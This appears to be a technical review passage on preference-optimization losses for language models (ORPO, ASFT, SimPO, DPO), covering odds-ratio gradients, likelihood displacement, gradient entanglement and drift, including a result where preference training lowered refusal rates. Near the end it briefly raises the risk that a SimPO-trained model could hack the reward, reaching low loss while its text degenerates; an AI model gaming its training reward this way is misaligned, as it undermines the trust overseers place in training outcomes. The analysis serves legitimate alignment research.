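*The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* points out that the odds score does not come from a reinforcement learning objective in the way that DPO's reward does. One can construct an objective that it nearly solves, however. Maximizing the average of r(x,y) − log(P/(1−P)) over the model's own answers and setting the derivative to zero gives

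r(x,y) = log( P/(1−P) ) + 1/( |y|(1−P) ) + c(x).

For a 200-token answer with P = 0.5, the extra term is 0.01. The objective adds a bonus for answers with P below one half and a penalty for those above it, so it discourages near-certainty more strongly than SimPO's entropy bonus does.

These results describe the odds term alone. Adding the supervised term changes the optimum, as it does in CPO.

### The case for odds over probability ratios

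Hong and colleagues chose odds because they wanted a mild contrast between preferred and rejected answers. They worried that using a ratio of probabilities, P_w/P_l, would suppress the rejected answers too strongly while the model was still learning to follow instructions from the preferred ones.

ORPO's odds term reaches the same loss with a smaller gap between the two answers' probabilities than a log probability ratio would. For example, if the preferred answer has P_w = 0.6 and the target loss corresponds to a score difference of 1, the log probability ratio requires P_l to fall to 0.6/e = 0.22. With log odds, the preferred answer's odds are 1.5, so the rejected answer's odds must be 1.5/e = 0.55, which corresponds to P_l = 0.36.

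"ORPO: Monolithic Preference Optimization without Reference Model" compares log odds ratios with log probability ratios on 50,000 random pairs of numbers between 0 and 1. The log odds ratios spread over a wider range, so a given pair of probabilities typically produces a larger score difference with the odds ratio.

But this is an argument about scale, and a multiplier β on the log probability ratio changes the scale just as well.

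| Score | P_l needed if P_w = 0.6 | P_l needed if P_w = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Log probability ratio, β = 0.2 | 0.004 | 0.0003 |
| Log probability ratio, β = 1 | 0.22 | 0.018 |
| Log probability ratio, β = 2 | 0.36 | 0.030 |
| Log odds ratio | 0.36 | 0.019 |

Hong and colleagues compared the odds ratio with probability ratios at β = 0.2 and β = 1, which both require a stronger contrast than the odds ratio does. At β = 2, the lower end of SimPO's recommended range, the probability ratio requires almost the same contrast as the odds ratio if P_w = 0.6. If P_w = 0.05, the odds hardly differ from the probabilities, so the odds ratio loses its advantage over the probability ratio at β = 1.

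The argument also doesn't apply to DPO, which Hong and colleagues name as a method that uses probability ratios. DPO sums log-likelihoods over tokens, so at β = 0.1 a reward difference of 1 requires the difference in summed log-likelihood between the two answers to change by 10. If both answers have 200 tokens, that is a very mild contrast of only 0.05 per token.

The ORPO paper compares the probability ratio and the odds ratio by training with each on UltraFeedback under the same hyperparameters. With the probability ratio, the average log-probability of rejected answers quickly fell below −4 (P below 0.02). With the odds ratio, this happened only after the model had begun to overfit. The test confirms that the odds ratio lowers the probability of rejected answers more gently at the same settings, but a probability ratio with a larger β might have been equally gentle.

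### The gradient

The gradient of the odds term, before multiplying by λ, is

∇L_odds = −δ · [ ∇log P(y_w|x) / (1 − P(y_w|x)) − ∇log P(y_l|x) / (1 − P(y_l|x)) ],

with δ = 1 / ( 1 + odds(y_w|x)/odds(y_l|x) ).

Hong and colleagues drop the leading minus sign in their derivation. The factor δ works like the weight in DPO and SimPO, and equals one half when the two answers are equally likely per token.

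The factor 1/(1−P) is particular to ORPO. It grows with the likelihood P, from 1.05 at P = 0.05 to 2 at P = 0.5 and 10 at P = 0.9. In their revised version of March 2024, Hong and colleagues still write that the factor amplifies the gradient when the likelihood is low, which is backwards. Their next sentence correctly describes adaptation to the preferred answers accelerating as the likelihood of those answers increases.

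The table shows how strongly the odds term pushes the average log-likelihood of each answer, compared with SimPO at β = 1 and γ = 0.

| P_w | P_l | Odds term, push up on preferred | Odds term, push down on rejected | SimPO, push on either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| 0.36 | 0.60 | 1.14 | 1.82 | 0.63 |
| 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.68 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| 0.90 | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.09 | 0.29 |
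| 0.90 | 0.90 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 0.50 |

ORPO's odds term pushes harder on whichever answer is more likely per token, whereas SimPO pushes equally on both. While the model ranks the pair wrongly, the odds term mainly lowers the probability of the rejected answer, and once the ranking is right, it mainly raises that of the preferred one. This difference is better support than the argument from scale for Hong and colleagues' claim that ORPO prioritizes the preferred answers, because no choice of β would make SimPO's two pushes unequal.

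The last row shows that pairs in which both answers are highly predictable, such as short formulaic replies, get about ten times the push of pairs with unlikely answers. This effect is less welcome, because there is no obvious reason why predictable pairs should be more informative.

The supervised term adds a constant upward push of 1 on the preferred answer. At λ = 0.1, with both answers at P = 0.37, the total push is 1.08 up on the preferred answer and 0.08 down on the rejected one, so ORPO at that setting is supervised fine-tuning with a small correction from the odds-ratio term.

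### Why supervised training needs a correction

Hong and colleagues ran a pilot experiment to show what goes wrong without the odds term. They fine-tuned OPT-350M, a small open model, on only the preferred answers in Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset. The log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers rose together, and the rejected answers sometimes became more likely than the preferred ones.

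*ORPO: Monolithic Preference Optimization without Reference Model* attributes the rise in the rejected answers' probability during supervised fine-tuning to the loss having no direct penalty for tokens outside the preferred answer. That isn't quite correct, because raising one token's probability lowers the probabilities of its competitors at the same position. A more likely reason is that the rejected answers come from the same kind of dialogue as the preferred ones. As the model learns the format, vocabulary and tone of an assistant's replies, any text with those features becomes more probable, including the rejected answers.

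They then trained the same model on the same data with ORPO at λ = 1. The preferred answers became about as likely as under supervised training, but this time the likelihood of the rejected answers fell.

### The supervised term as an anchor

The odds term alone can't keep the preferred answer's likelihood high, because it depends only on the ratio of the odds. With P_w = 0.6 and P_l = 0.36, the odds ratio is 2.67 and the odds term's loss is 0.32. With P_w = 0.1 and P_l = 0.04, both values are the same, but the supervised loss rises from 0.51 to 2.30.

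Averaged over the data, the usual supervised loss is the forward KL divergence KL(p_w ‖ π_θ) plus a constant, where p_w is the distribution of preferred answers. ORPO averages the loss over tokens, which weights each answer in that distribution by 1/|y|. The penalty in RLHF is the reverse KL divergence, KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref). The forward divergence averages over answers in the data and the reverse over the model's own answers, so they penalize different mistakes.

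Suppose the target gives three answers the probabilities 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02.

| Model's probabilities | Mistake | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | Almost never gives the second good answer | 1.58 | 0.63 |
| 0.30, 0.30, 0.40 | Often gives the rare third answer | 0.42 | 0.90 |

Forward divergence is larger for a model that gives too little probability to a good answer, while reverse divergence is larger for one that often gives answers that are unlikely under the target distribution. Because a supervised term minimizes forward divergence, it keeps the preferred answers probable but is less effective at stopping the model from producing answers that are absent from the data.

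The two penalties also usually have different targets, since the supervised term pulls the model towards the preferred answers rather than towards its starting point. In UltraFeedback these answers came from a mixture of other models, so the supervised term can move a model far from where it started. For ORPO this is intended, because the starting point is a pretrained model that can't yet follow instructions well. The supervised term also gives ORPO a source of fluency that SimPO's loss lacks, since every preferred answer is an example of fluent text.

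How well the anchor holds depends on λ. Hong and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback with three values.

| λ | Preferred answers' log-probability | Rejected answers' log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Rises | Does not fall, stays close to the preferred |
| 0.5 | Rises | Falls |
| 1.0 | Falls | Falls further |

The last row shows likelihood displacement despite the supervised term. Both terms directly raise the preferred answer's likelihood, so the drop must come through the parameters that different answers share. An update that makes a rejected answer less likely does the same to similar text, which often includes the preferred answer. With OPT-350M, λ = 1 kept the preferred answers as likely as supervised training did, but this result evidently doesn't generalize to other models and datasets.

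On MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn questions, the Mistral model trained with λ = 1 did worse than the one trained with λ = 0.1 on extraction, mathematics and reasoning, but better on humanities, STEM and role-play. Hong and colleagues think that a large λ adapts the model too closely to the preferred answers in the training set, which helps with open-ended questions but hurts when there is one correct answer. The likelihood curves don't fit this explanation well, because the preferred answers became less likely at λ = 1.

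### Diversity of the answers

Hong and colleagues also compared how much answers vary in ORPO and DPO models. They sampled five answers to each of 160 AlpacaEval prompts, converted them to vectors with Gemini Pro and averaged the cosine similarity, which is higher when answers are more alike.

| Model | Similarity between answers to one prompt | Similarity between answers to different prompts |
|---|---|---|
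| Phi-2, DPO | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Phi-2, ORPO | 0.89 | 0.52 |
| Llama 2 7B, DPO | 0.89 | 0.57 |
| Llama 2 7B, ORPO | 0.90 | 0.51 |

ORPO's answers were more alike for the same prompt and less alike across different prompts. Hong and colleagues conclude that ORPO puts high probability on the desired tokens and makes answers more specific to the instruction. The first conclusion fits the loss, because the dataset has one preferred answer per prompt, the supervised term raises that answer's probability, and the odds reward keeps growing as P approaches 1.

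However, the DPO models are a weak baseline. Hong and colleagues could not evaluate the DPO-trained Llama 2 model's answers on AlpacaEval, and the DPO-trained Phi-2 model won less than 1% of its AlpacaEval 2 comparisons, while the ORPO-trained one won 6%. A model that often misses the point of a question will give more varied answers to it, so the comparison can't separate a loss of useful variety from an improvement in following instructions. It also omits the models before preference training, so it can't show whether either method reduced diversity.

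### ASFT

A closely related loss shows what the comparison inside ORPO's odds term contributes. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *ASFT*, score each answer separately instead of comparing the two. Their loss uses the same log odds:

L_ASFT = −log P(y_w|x) − λ [ log σ( log odds(y_w|x) ) + log σ( −log odds(y_l|x) ) ].

The logistic function undoes the log odds, since σ(log(P/(1−P))) = P. The loss therefore simplifies to

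L_ASFT = −(1 + λ) log P(y_w|x) − λ log(1 − P(y_l|x)).

This is supervised fine-tuning with a larger weight, plus an "unlikelihood" penalty on the rejected answer, and the odds have disappeared. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* gives this simplification and shows how the two losses are related:

L_ORPO = L_ASFT + λ log( P_w(1 − P_l) + P_l(1 − P_w) ).

If two independent coins land heads with probabilities P_w and P_l, then ASFT's bracketed part, with its sign reversed, is the negative log-probability that the first lands heads and the second tails. ORPO's odds term is the negative log of the same probability, conditional on exactly one coin landing heads. This conditioning adds the log-probability that exactly one lands heads, which is never positive, so the ORPO loss is never larger than the ASFT loss.

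With this conditioning, the odds term does not penalize a drop in the preferred answer's likelihood if both answers' odds fall by the same factor. When P_w and P_l fall from 0.6 and 0.36 to 0.1 and 0.04, the odds term stays at 0.32, but ASFT's corresponding part rises from 0.96 to 2.34. The push on the rejected answer also differs. In ASFT it equals that answer's odds, whatever the likelihood of the preferred answer. It is 9 at P_l = 0.9 and only 0.05 at P_l = 0.05, so ASFT mostly stops pushing on a rejected answer once it is unlikely.

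Wang and colleagues argue that Bradley-Terry losses, including DPO's, lower the rejected answer faster than they raise the preferred one, because the derivative with respect to the rejected answer's probability is larger. This is true when the rejected answer is the less likely of the two, but only if the derivatives are taken with respect to probabilities. With respect to log-likelihoods, DPO's two derivatives are equal in size. Wang and colleagues also claim that ASFT isn't sensitive to the model it starts from and that it consistently outperforms existing methods, but the later comparison supports neither claim.

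### Training in one stage or two

*The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* tests ORPO's main claimed advantage, its single training stage, by training Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback in three ways. In the two-stage versions, the model first trains on the preferred answers alone. The scores are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Starting model | Supervised term kept in the loss | ORPO | ASFT |
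|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | Yes (original method) | 14.8 | 14.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuned | Yes | 13.4 | 11.4 |
| Supervised fine-tuned | No | 24.1 | 16.4 |

Supervised fine-tuning alone scored 6.7, and DPO after it scored 23.4. ORPO therefore matched DPO once the supervised term had its own stage. A separate stage didn't help when the supervised term was also in the loss, so the gain came from removing the term from preference training.

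The paper's theoretical reason for removing the supervised term is that the preference parts of ORPO and ASFT already contain −log P(y_w|x). This is a good reason for ASFT, where the supervised term only changes a coefficient. In ORPO, the correction term cancels the anchoring effect, as the example with 0.6 and 0.1 shows, so the supervised term isn't redundant. A more plausible explanation for the result is that the supervised term dominates the gradient and keeps the model imitating answers it has already learned.

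The size of the gain is less certain than its direction. The best λ for the original one-stage methods was 1.0, the largest value searched, and the best learning rate for ORPO with the supervised term was also the highest tried, from either starting model. A wider search might have narrowed the gap, though the preference for a large λ also suggests that less supervised weight was better. The test also used a single model and dataset.

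The supervised stage can be short. All the preference methods tested reached at least 95% of the score they got with all 207,865 UltraChat conversations when this stage used only about a tenth of them. When it used 1% to 5%, DPO and IPO, which keep a reference model, did better than the others.

### Adding a temperature to the odds

The original ORPO has no β. The same paper adds one by multiplying both log odds:

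L = −log σ( β log odds(y_w|x) − β log odds(y_l|x) ).

Tuning β raised ORPO's win rate by 7.0 points on Reddit summaries and 3.5 points on AlpacaEval 2, using the learning rate that worked best at β = 1. ASFT's win rate rose more, by 43.4 and 8.3 points respectively. Tuning could not have lowered these scores, because the search included β = 1 and kept the best score.

The best values of β for ORPO on summarization and instruction following were between 0.2 and 0.7. At these values, the odds ratio no longer gives the mild contrast between responses that Hong and colleagues wanted from it. For example, at β = 0.5 and P_w = 0.6, a score difference of 1 requires P_l = 0.17, which is a stronger contrast than the P_l = 0.22 required by a plain probability ratio. This suggests that a mild contrast is no advantage after a supervised stage. It doesn't refute Hong and colleagues' concern about strong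 contrasts, which applied to models still learning to follow instructions.

On mathematics problems, the best β was 0.001 for Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.005 for the 14B model. At β = 0.005, even a log-odds gap of 20 lowers a pair's weight δ only from 0.50 to 0.475. The logistic function therefore has almost no effect, since every pair keeps practically the same weight throughout training, and training ends because the data runs out or the learning rate decays to zero.

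### Odds compared with other scores

When ORPO has a separate supervised stage and a tuned β, it differs from DPO only in the score it compares, and from ASFT only in that it compares the two answers. The mathematics tests show most clearly which difference matters, because their answers can be checked without a judge. The table shows average accuracy over six benchmarks.

| Method | Score | Compares the two answers | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 2.5 14B |
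|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Log-ratio to reference | Yes | 30.2% | 32.8% |
| ORPO | Log odds | Yes | 29.7% | 32.8% |
| ASFT | Log odds | No | 29.0% | 30.8% |

Replacing the reference ratio with the odds changed little. Dropping the comparison between answers lowered the score by two points on the larger model and by less than one on the smaller. In instruction following, the four methods that compare answers also scored higher than the four that don't on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, but results were mixed on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model.

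The paper's explanation is that some prompts have higher scores than others for all their answers. A loss that compares answers to the same prompt is unaffected by this bias, while a loss that scores them separately uses some of the model's capacity to correct for it. In a simulation with very small neural networks, the two kinds of loss were equally accurate when there was no such bias. When it was added, the comparing losses were more accurate for networks of intermediate size, and the gap closed for larger ones. This matches the pattern in the language models, but a network with a handful of hidden units is a very simplified model of one with billions of parameters.

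The odds score seems harder to tune than DPO's. On Llama 3.1 8B, ORPO's best configuration had a higher length-controlled win rate than DPO's (28.3 vs. 26.8), but its three best configurations had a lower average (25.7 vs. 26.2). Across the whole search, the methods with a reference model were generally less likely to lose quality at unsuitable combinations of learning rate and β.

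## Drift from the starting model in offline training

SimPO and ORPO train on a fixed set of answers with no KL penalty, so neither loss measures how far the model has moved from its starting point. DPO's loss includes the starting model, but this limits drift less than one might expect, as a small example shows.

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, each one token long. The starting model gives them probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The judge preferred A to B, and C never appears in the data. Training could lead to either of two models.

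| Quantity | Model 1: (0.5, 0.05, 0.45) | Model 2: (0.1, 0.01, 0.89) |
|---|---|---|
| SimPO loss, β = 2, γ = 1 | 0.027 | 0.027 |
| DPO loss, β = 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| ORPO loss, λ = 0.1 | 0.70 | 2.31 |
| KL divergence from the starting model | 0.20 | 0.80 |

As in the three-action example from Contrastive Preference Learning, only the ratio of A's probability to B's matters here. Both models make A ten times as likely as B, so they have the same SimPO loss and the same DPO loss, although Model 2 usually gives C. Changing DPO's reference model would not separate them, because the reference adds the same constant to both models' reward margins. ORPO's supervised term does differ between them. It is 0.69 for the model that gives A a probability of 0.5 and 2.30 for the one that gives A a probability of 0.1.

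An explicit KL penalty would also favor Model 1. DPO is derived from an objective with such a penalty, but the derivation assumes that the reward for every answer is known. Comparing A with B does not determine C's reward, and any probability for C is optimal for some value of that reward.

C's probability therefore depends on how gradient descent changes the model. If training could adjust each answer's score independently, it would raise A's score, lower B's by the same amount and leave C's alone. Once A was ten times as likely as B, the probabilities of A, B and C would be 0.73, 0.07 and 0.20, so C would have become less likely. In a language model, however, the scores of all answers depend on the same parameters.

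### Likelihood displacement

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, introduced the term likelihood displacement for a fall in the preferred answers' probability during training. They call the displacement benign if the probability moves to answers that are about as good, such as "yes" instead of "Yes", and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

They produced it in a very simple setting. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to use a single token to agree or disagree with it. After supervised training on the preferred tokens, they trained each model with DPO on one prompt. The figures are averages over ten runs with different prompts, and the last column gives the largest fall during training.

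| Model | Preferred token | Rejected token | Preferred token's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 |

When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the displaced probability went mainly to other spellings of "yes", which is harmless, but much of it went to "Yes" when OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never". Earlier work attributed displacement to limited model capacity, long answers or interference between training examples. Displacement occurred here with a single prompt and one-token answers, so neither long answers nor interference between examples is necessary to cause it.

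This happens because of how a model computes its probabilities. The network turns the text so far into a vector, the hidden embedding. Each token in the vocabulary also has a vector, its unembedding, and the token's score is the inner product of the two. Training on a pair moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the preferred token's unembedding minus the rejected token's. This also raises the score of every other token whose unembedding points in that direction.

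Training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" can also make "Yes" more likely, as a one-dimensional example shows. Suppose the hidden embedding is a single number h, and the unembeddings are +1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −2 for "Never". The logit of "No" exceeds that of "Never" by −h − (−2h) = h, so training increases h, which is also the logit of "Yes".

| Increase in h | No | Never | Yes | Ratio of No to Never |
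|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 17 |
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.01 | 0.46 | 46 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.001 | 0.86 | 126 |

The ratio of the preferred token's probability to the rejected token's improves at every step, while the model's answer changes from "No" to "Yes". The two tokens are close in meaning, so subtracting one token's vector from the other's cancels most of what they represent and leaves a direction that points away from both.

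For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derive a measure of similarity that they call the CHES score (centered hidden embedding similarity). Writing H_w and H_l for the sums of the hidden embeddings over the tokens of the preferred and rejected answers, it is

CHES = ⟨H_w, H_l⟩ − ‖H_w‖².

The derivation assumes that training can set hidden embeddings directly. This is a considerable simplification, so the test of the score matters more than the proof. Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by CHES score, took groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking, and trained a model on each group with DPO. The preferred answers' log-likelihood fell more in groups with higher scores and rose in the lowest-scoring groups. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one answer into the other, did not predict displacement.

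In pairs with high scores, the rejected answer was often longer than the preferred one. Hidden embeddings of different answers nearly always have positive inner products, so a longer rejected answer adds more positive terms to the score.

### Displacement in safety training

Displacement made two chat models refuse fewer unsafe requests when Razin and colleagues trained them to refuse. They sampled two answers to each request, had a judge model label refusals as preferable, and trained with DPO. On the training prompts, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. The rates fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts.

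For more than 70% of the prompts, both sampled answers were refusals, so most training pairs were much like "No" and "Never". Training the models only on pairs of non-refusals caused the same damage.

Adding a supervised term to the loss prevented the fall. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-corrected CHES scores raised refusal rates by more. Keeping up to about 15% of the pairs also worked, but refusal rates fell again when more were kept. This is a good argument for training on pairs with clearly different answers, though it means discarding most of the data.

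These experiments used DPO and IPO, not SimPO, but the main analysis covers any loss that depends on the difference between the summed log-likelihoods of the preferred and rejected responses, with or without a reference model. In DPO, the reference model changes the size of each pair's gradient but not its direction.

### Gradient entanglement

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, describe the same problem through the gradients of the two answers. Let g_w and g_l be the gradients of the preferred and rejected answers' summed log-likelihoods. After a small DPO step, the two log-likelihoods change by approximately

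Δ log π(y_w|x) ≈ C ( ‖g_w‖² − ⟨g_w, g_l⟩ ),

Δ log π(y_l|x) ≈ C ( ⟨g_w, g_l⟩ − ‖g_l‖² ),

where C is a positive number that depends on the step size and the pair's weight. The inner product ⟨g_w, g_l⟩ is large when an update that makes one answer more likely does the same to the other. The gap between the answers always grows, because the first change minus the second is C‖g_w − g_l‖². But if the inner product is larger than ‖g_w‖², the preferred answer becomes less likely, and if it is larger than ‖g_l‖², the rejected answer becomes more likely. Yuan and colleagues call this dependence of each answer on the other's gradient "gradient entanglement".

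Answer length can determine whether the preferred answer's likelihood rises or falls. Suppose the preferred answer has 100 tokens and the rejected one 200, the gradient norm per token is the same for both, and the cosine between their gradients is 0.6. In units of the per-token gradient, ‖g_w‖² is 10,000 and the inner product of the two gradients is 0.6 × 100 × 200 = 12,000. Because the inner product is larger, DPO lowers the preferred answer's likelihood. SimPO divides each gradient by the answer's length, which makes the squared norm 1 and the inner product 0.6, so the preferred answer becomes more likely.

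SimPO should therefore cause less displacement than DPO when the lengths within pairs differ greatly, as Yuan and colleagues also conclude. Normalization can't fully prevent displacement, because the per-token gradients can also differ in size. If the rejected answer's gradient is 1.5 times as large as the preferred answer's and their cosine is 0.8, their inner product is 1.2 times the squared norm of the preferred answer's gradient, so the preferred answer's likelihood falls under SimPO too. This probably gets worse during training, since a token's gradient shrinks as its probability approaches 1 and grows as its probability falls.

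In experiments on Reddit summaries with Mistral 7B, SimPO lowered the average log-likelihoods of both the preferred and rejected answers, and DPO lowered their summed log-likelihoods. CPO, RRHF and SLiC-HF, which have supervised terms, raised the preferred answer's likelihood. This agrees with the formula, because a supervised term increases the weight on g_w and leaves the weight on g_l unchanged.

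Wording shared by both answers in a pair also affects whether the preferred answer becomes more likely. Yuan and colleagues trained GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of tweets, using pairs that differed only in the word "positive" or "negative". The preferred answer's probability rose when the answers were one word long, fell when they took the form "Positive sentiment.", and fell further when they took the form "Positive sentiment based on my judgement."

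The loss pushes the probability of each word in the shared ending up after "positive" and down after "negative", the wrong label. Because the two contexts are so similar, both pushes act on nearly the same parameters. If the ending is slightly less predictable after "negative", the downward push is larger, so the net push is downward.

The rise for one-word answers and the "No" and "Never" result come from different setups, which may explain why they seem to contradict each other. In the theorem that predicts the rise, Yuan and colleagues freeze the hidden embedding and train only the output layer, which removes the mechanism in the one-dimensional example. "Positive" and "negative" are also much easier to separate than two ways of refusing.

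Their analysis suggests a way to prevent both problems. If the weights on the gradients g_w and g_l are inversely proportional to the gradients' lengths, the preferred answer can't become less likely and the rejected one can't become more likely, at least for small steps on a single pair. This is because an inner product is never larger than the product of the two vectors' lengths (the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality). The weighting doesn't address interference between different pairs.

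### SimPO's measured drift

Meng and colleagues give three reasons why a model trained with SimPO stays near the starting model without a KL penalty: the learning rate is small, the preference data cover many subjects and tasks, and language models can learn from new data without forgetting what they knew.

The SimPO paper also measured the KL divergence from the starting model in the Mistral-Base setup. The divergence was reasonably small, and increasing β reduced it for both SimPO and DPO, with a stronger effect for DPO at high values of β. However, the paper measured this on preferred answers from a held-out set, not on answers that the trained model wrote. The measurement could therefore miss drift towards text that resembles neither answer in a pair, like answer C in the example.

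In SimPO, β determines how soon a pair stops having much effect. It doesn't set the strength of a penalty, because the loss has none. With the Mistral-Base settings, β = 2 and γ = 1.6, a pair's weight falls to 10% of its maximum when the preferred answer's average log-likelihood exceeds the rejected answer's by 1.9. With β = 10 and γ = 3, which Meng and colleagues used for Llama-3-Instruct after relabelling its data with a stronger reward model, a difference of 0.52 is enough.

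On Mistral-Base, a smaller β gave a higher win rate on AlpacaEval 2 despite a larger KL divergence from the starting model. Meng and colleagues suggest that staying close to a weak starting model does not help. They also note that a β as large as 10 worked better in some other settings, including Llama-3-Instruct.

The low learning rate is the most convincing of the three reasons. SimPO's best learning rates in the four original setups were between 3 × 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶, which is 20 to 67 times lower than the rate for supervised fine-tuning in the Base setups. One pass through UltraFeedback's roughly 63,000 pairs in batches of 128 takes about 500 updates. SimPO's optimizer, Adam, typically changes a parameter by no more than about the learning rate in each update, so few parameters can move by more than 0.0005 in total. However, small coordinated changes to billions of parameters can still change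 the output a lot.

After users reported that the released Llama 3 models had become worse at mathematics and general knowledge, Meng and colleagues retrained Llama-3-8B-Instruct at several learning rates. The models were scored on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, without worked examples in either case.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | GSM8K | MMLU |
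|---|---|---|---|
| Before SimPO | 26.0 | 78.5 | 61.7 |
| SimPO, 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 38.8 | 77.9 | 62.6 |
| SimPO, 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 44.6 | 77.0 | 62.3 |
| SimPO, 10⁻⁶ | 53.7 | 57.4 | 54.9 |

At a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, the model got about two thirds of the improvement in chat and lost only 1.5 points on GSM8K. Doubling the learning rate produced the rest of the improvement but lowered the GSM8K score by another 20 points. The released model in the last row used β = 10, which makes pairs lose their weight early, but this did not prevent the drop.

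Gemma 2 9B behaved differently. At learning rates from 6 × 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶, its GSM8K score stayed between 87.4 and 88.3, compared with 87.4 before training, and MMLU fell by at most 1.2 points. Meng and colleagues have no explanation for the difference. The difference weakens their third reason, since evidently only some models are robust to forgetting. A learning rate that is safe for one model may therefore not be safe for another.

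### Losses in mathematics

SimPO hurts performance at mathematics, as other preference optimization methods commonly do. Meng and colleagues tested the models from their 2024 comparison on a standard version of GSM8K, with five worked examples in the prompt.

| Method | Reference model | Supervised term | Mistral-Base | Mistral-Instruct | Llama-3-Base | Llama-3-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
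| Starting model | – | – | 28.1 | 40.5 | 46.3 | 68.7 |
| DPO | Yes | No | 21.8 | 40.3 | 38.7 | 49.8 |
| SimPO | No | No | 22.2 | 35.3 | 31.5 | 50.7 |
| RRHF | No | Yes | 4.8 | 37.8 | 44.3 | 66.1 |
| SLiC-HF | No | Yes | 33.7 | 39.7 | 48.8 | 66.6 |
| CPO | No | Yes | 33.1 | 38.7 | 46.9 | 67.4 |
| ORPO | No | Yes | 42.2 | 36.9 | 50.0 | 64.6 |

DPO's scores fell slightly more than SimPO's on both Llama-3-Instruct and Mistral-Base, so its reference model did little to prevent the drop in those setups. It helped in the other two, where DPO scored five and seven points higher than SimPO.

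The supervised term made a larger difference. On both Llama setups, all four methods with such a term scored above both methods without one. But RRHF, which also has one, scored only 4.8 on Mistral-Base, which suggests that a supervised term does not guarantee a good score.

The supervised term seems to teach the model as well as limit its drift. SLiC-HF, CPO and ORPO improved on the starting model in both Base setups, where the preferred answers came from a mixture of other models, some of them stronger. In the Instruct setups, where the preferred answers were the starting model's own, all three scored about one to four points lower than the starting model.

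Meng and colleagues suggest several possible reasons for the losses, including the training data, the hyperparameters and a mismatch between the chat formats used in training and testing. The format can't be the whole explanation, because the Llama model trained at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ also lost 21 points in the test without worked examples. They also suggest likelihood displacement. A wrong solution to a mathematics problem may share much of its wording with a right one, and the two may differ in only a single digit.

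Other abilities changed little or improved. On Llama-3-Instruct, SimPO lowered the MMLU score from 67.1 to 65.6 but raised the score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, from 51.7 to 60.7. A single KL divergence value can't show which abilities a model has lost.

### Over-optimization and the χ² penalty

A common argument for dropping a KL penalty in offline training is that the model never learns from its own output, so it can't discover text that earns an undeserved reward. Çağatan and Akgün point out that the implicit reward can become unreliable as the model changes. They cite a 2024 study of over-optimization by Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, who report that DPO and similar methods can start getting worse before finishing one pass through the data.

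Their own SimPO runs with Pythia 1B over-optimized at a learning rate that suits DPO, and also showed extreme falls in likelihood. They conclude that a reference model is neither necessary nor sufficient to prevent over-optimization in offline training, and that stability depends on how the learning rate, margin and model capacity interact. This conclusion fits the Llama and Gemma results. Meng and colleagues warn that a model trained with SimPO could in principle hack the reward, reaching a low loss while its text degenerates, although they did not see this with well-tuned settings.

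The KL penalty that DPO inherits may also be too weak. In the solution to the KL-regularized objective, an answer's probability grows exponentially with its reward, so a single overrated answer can become vastly more common. Çağatan and Akgün cite Huang and colleagues, who propose a penalty based on the χ² divergence to make training more pessimistic about such answers. The χ² divergence depends on the square of the probability ratio and not on its logarithm. Adding β times half of it to the KL penalty changes the relation between reward and model to

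r(x,y) = β [ z + log z ] + b(x), where z = π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)

and b(x) is a shift that depends only on the prompt. Suppose the reward model overrates a very rare answer by 10β. The KL penalty alone lets that answer become about 22,000 times as likely as under the reference model, while the combined penalty limits the increase to a factor of about 9.

Using β(z + log z) as the implicit reward in DPO's loss also separates the two models in the three-answer example. At β = 1, the loss is 0.044 for Model 1 and 0.102 for Model 2, because z for the preferred answer is 1.25 in Model 1 and 0.25 in Model 2. But the added βz term gives only limited protection against displacement. Once an answer is less likely than under the reference model, z lies between 0 and 1, so any further fall can lower βz by at most β. At β = 0.1, that is too little to keep a long answer's probability from falling. The term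 is much better at stopping an answer from becoming too likely.

Çağatan and Akgün could not reproduce the published results for χ² regularization. The method also needs a reference model, so it is not a direct remedy for SimPO.

### Supervised terms and reshaped rewards

The simplest way to limit drift without a reference model is to add a supervised term to the SimPO loss. Meng and colleagues tried this on Llama-3-Instruct with the relabelled data. The GSM8K score rose from 55.7 to 64.1, which recovered most of the earlier drop, but the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 53.7 to 41.4. The term limits the changes that judges reward as well as the drift. Meng and colleagues leave open whether a different weight on the term would give a better compromise.

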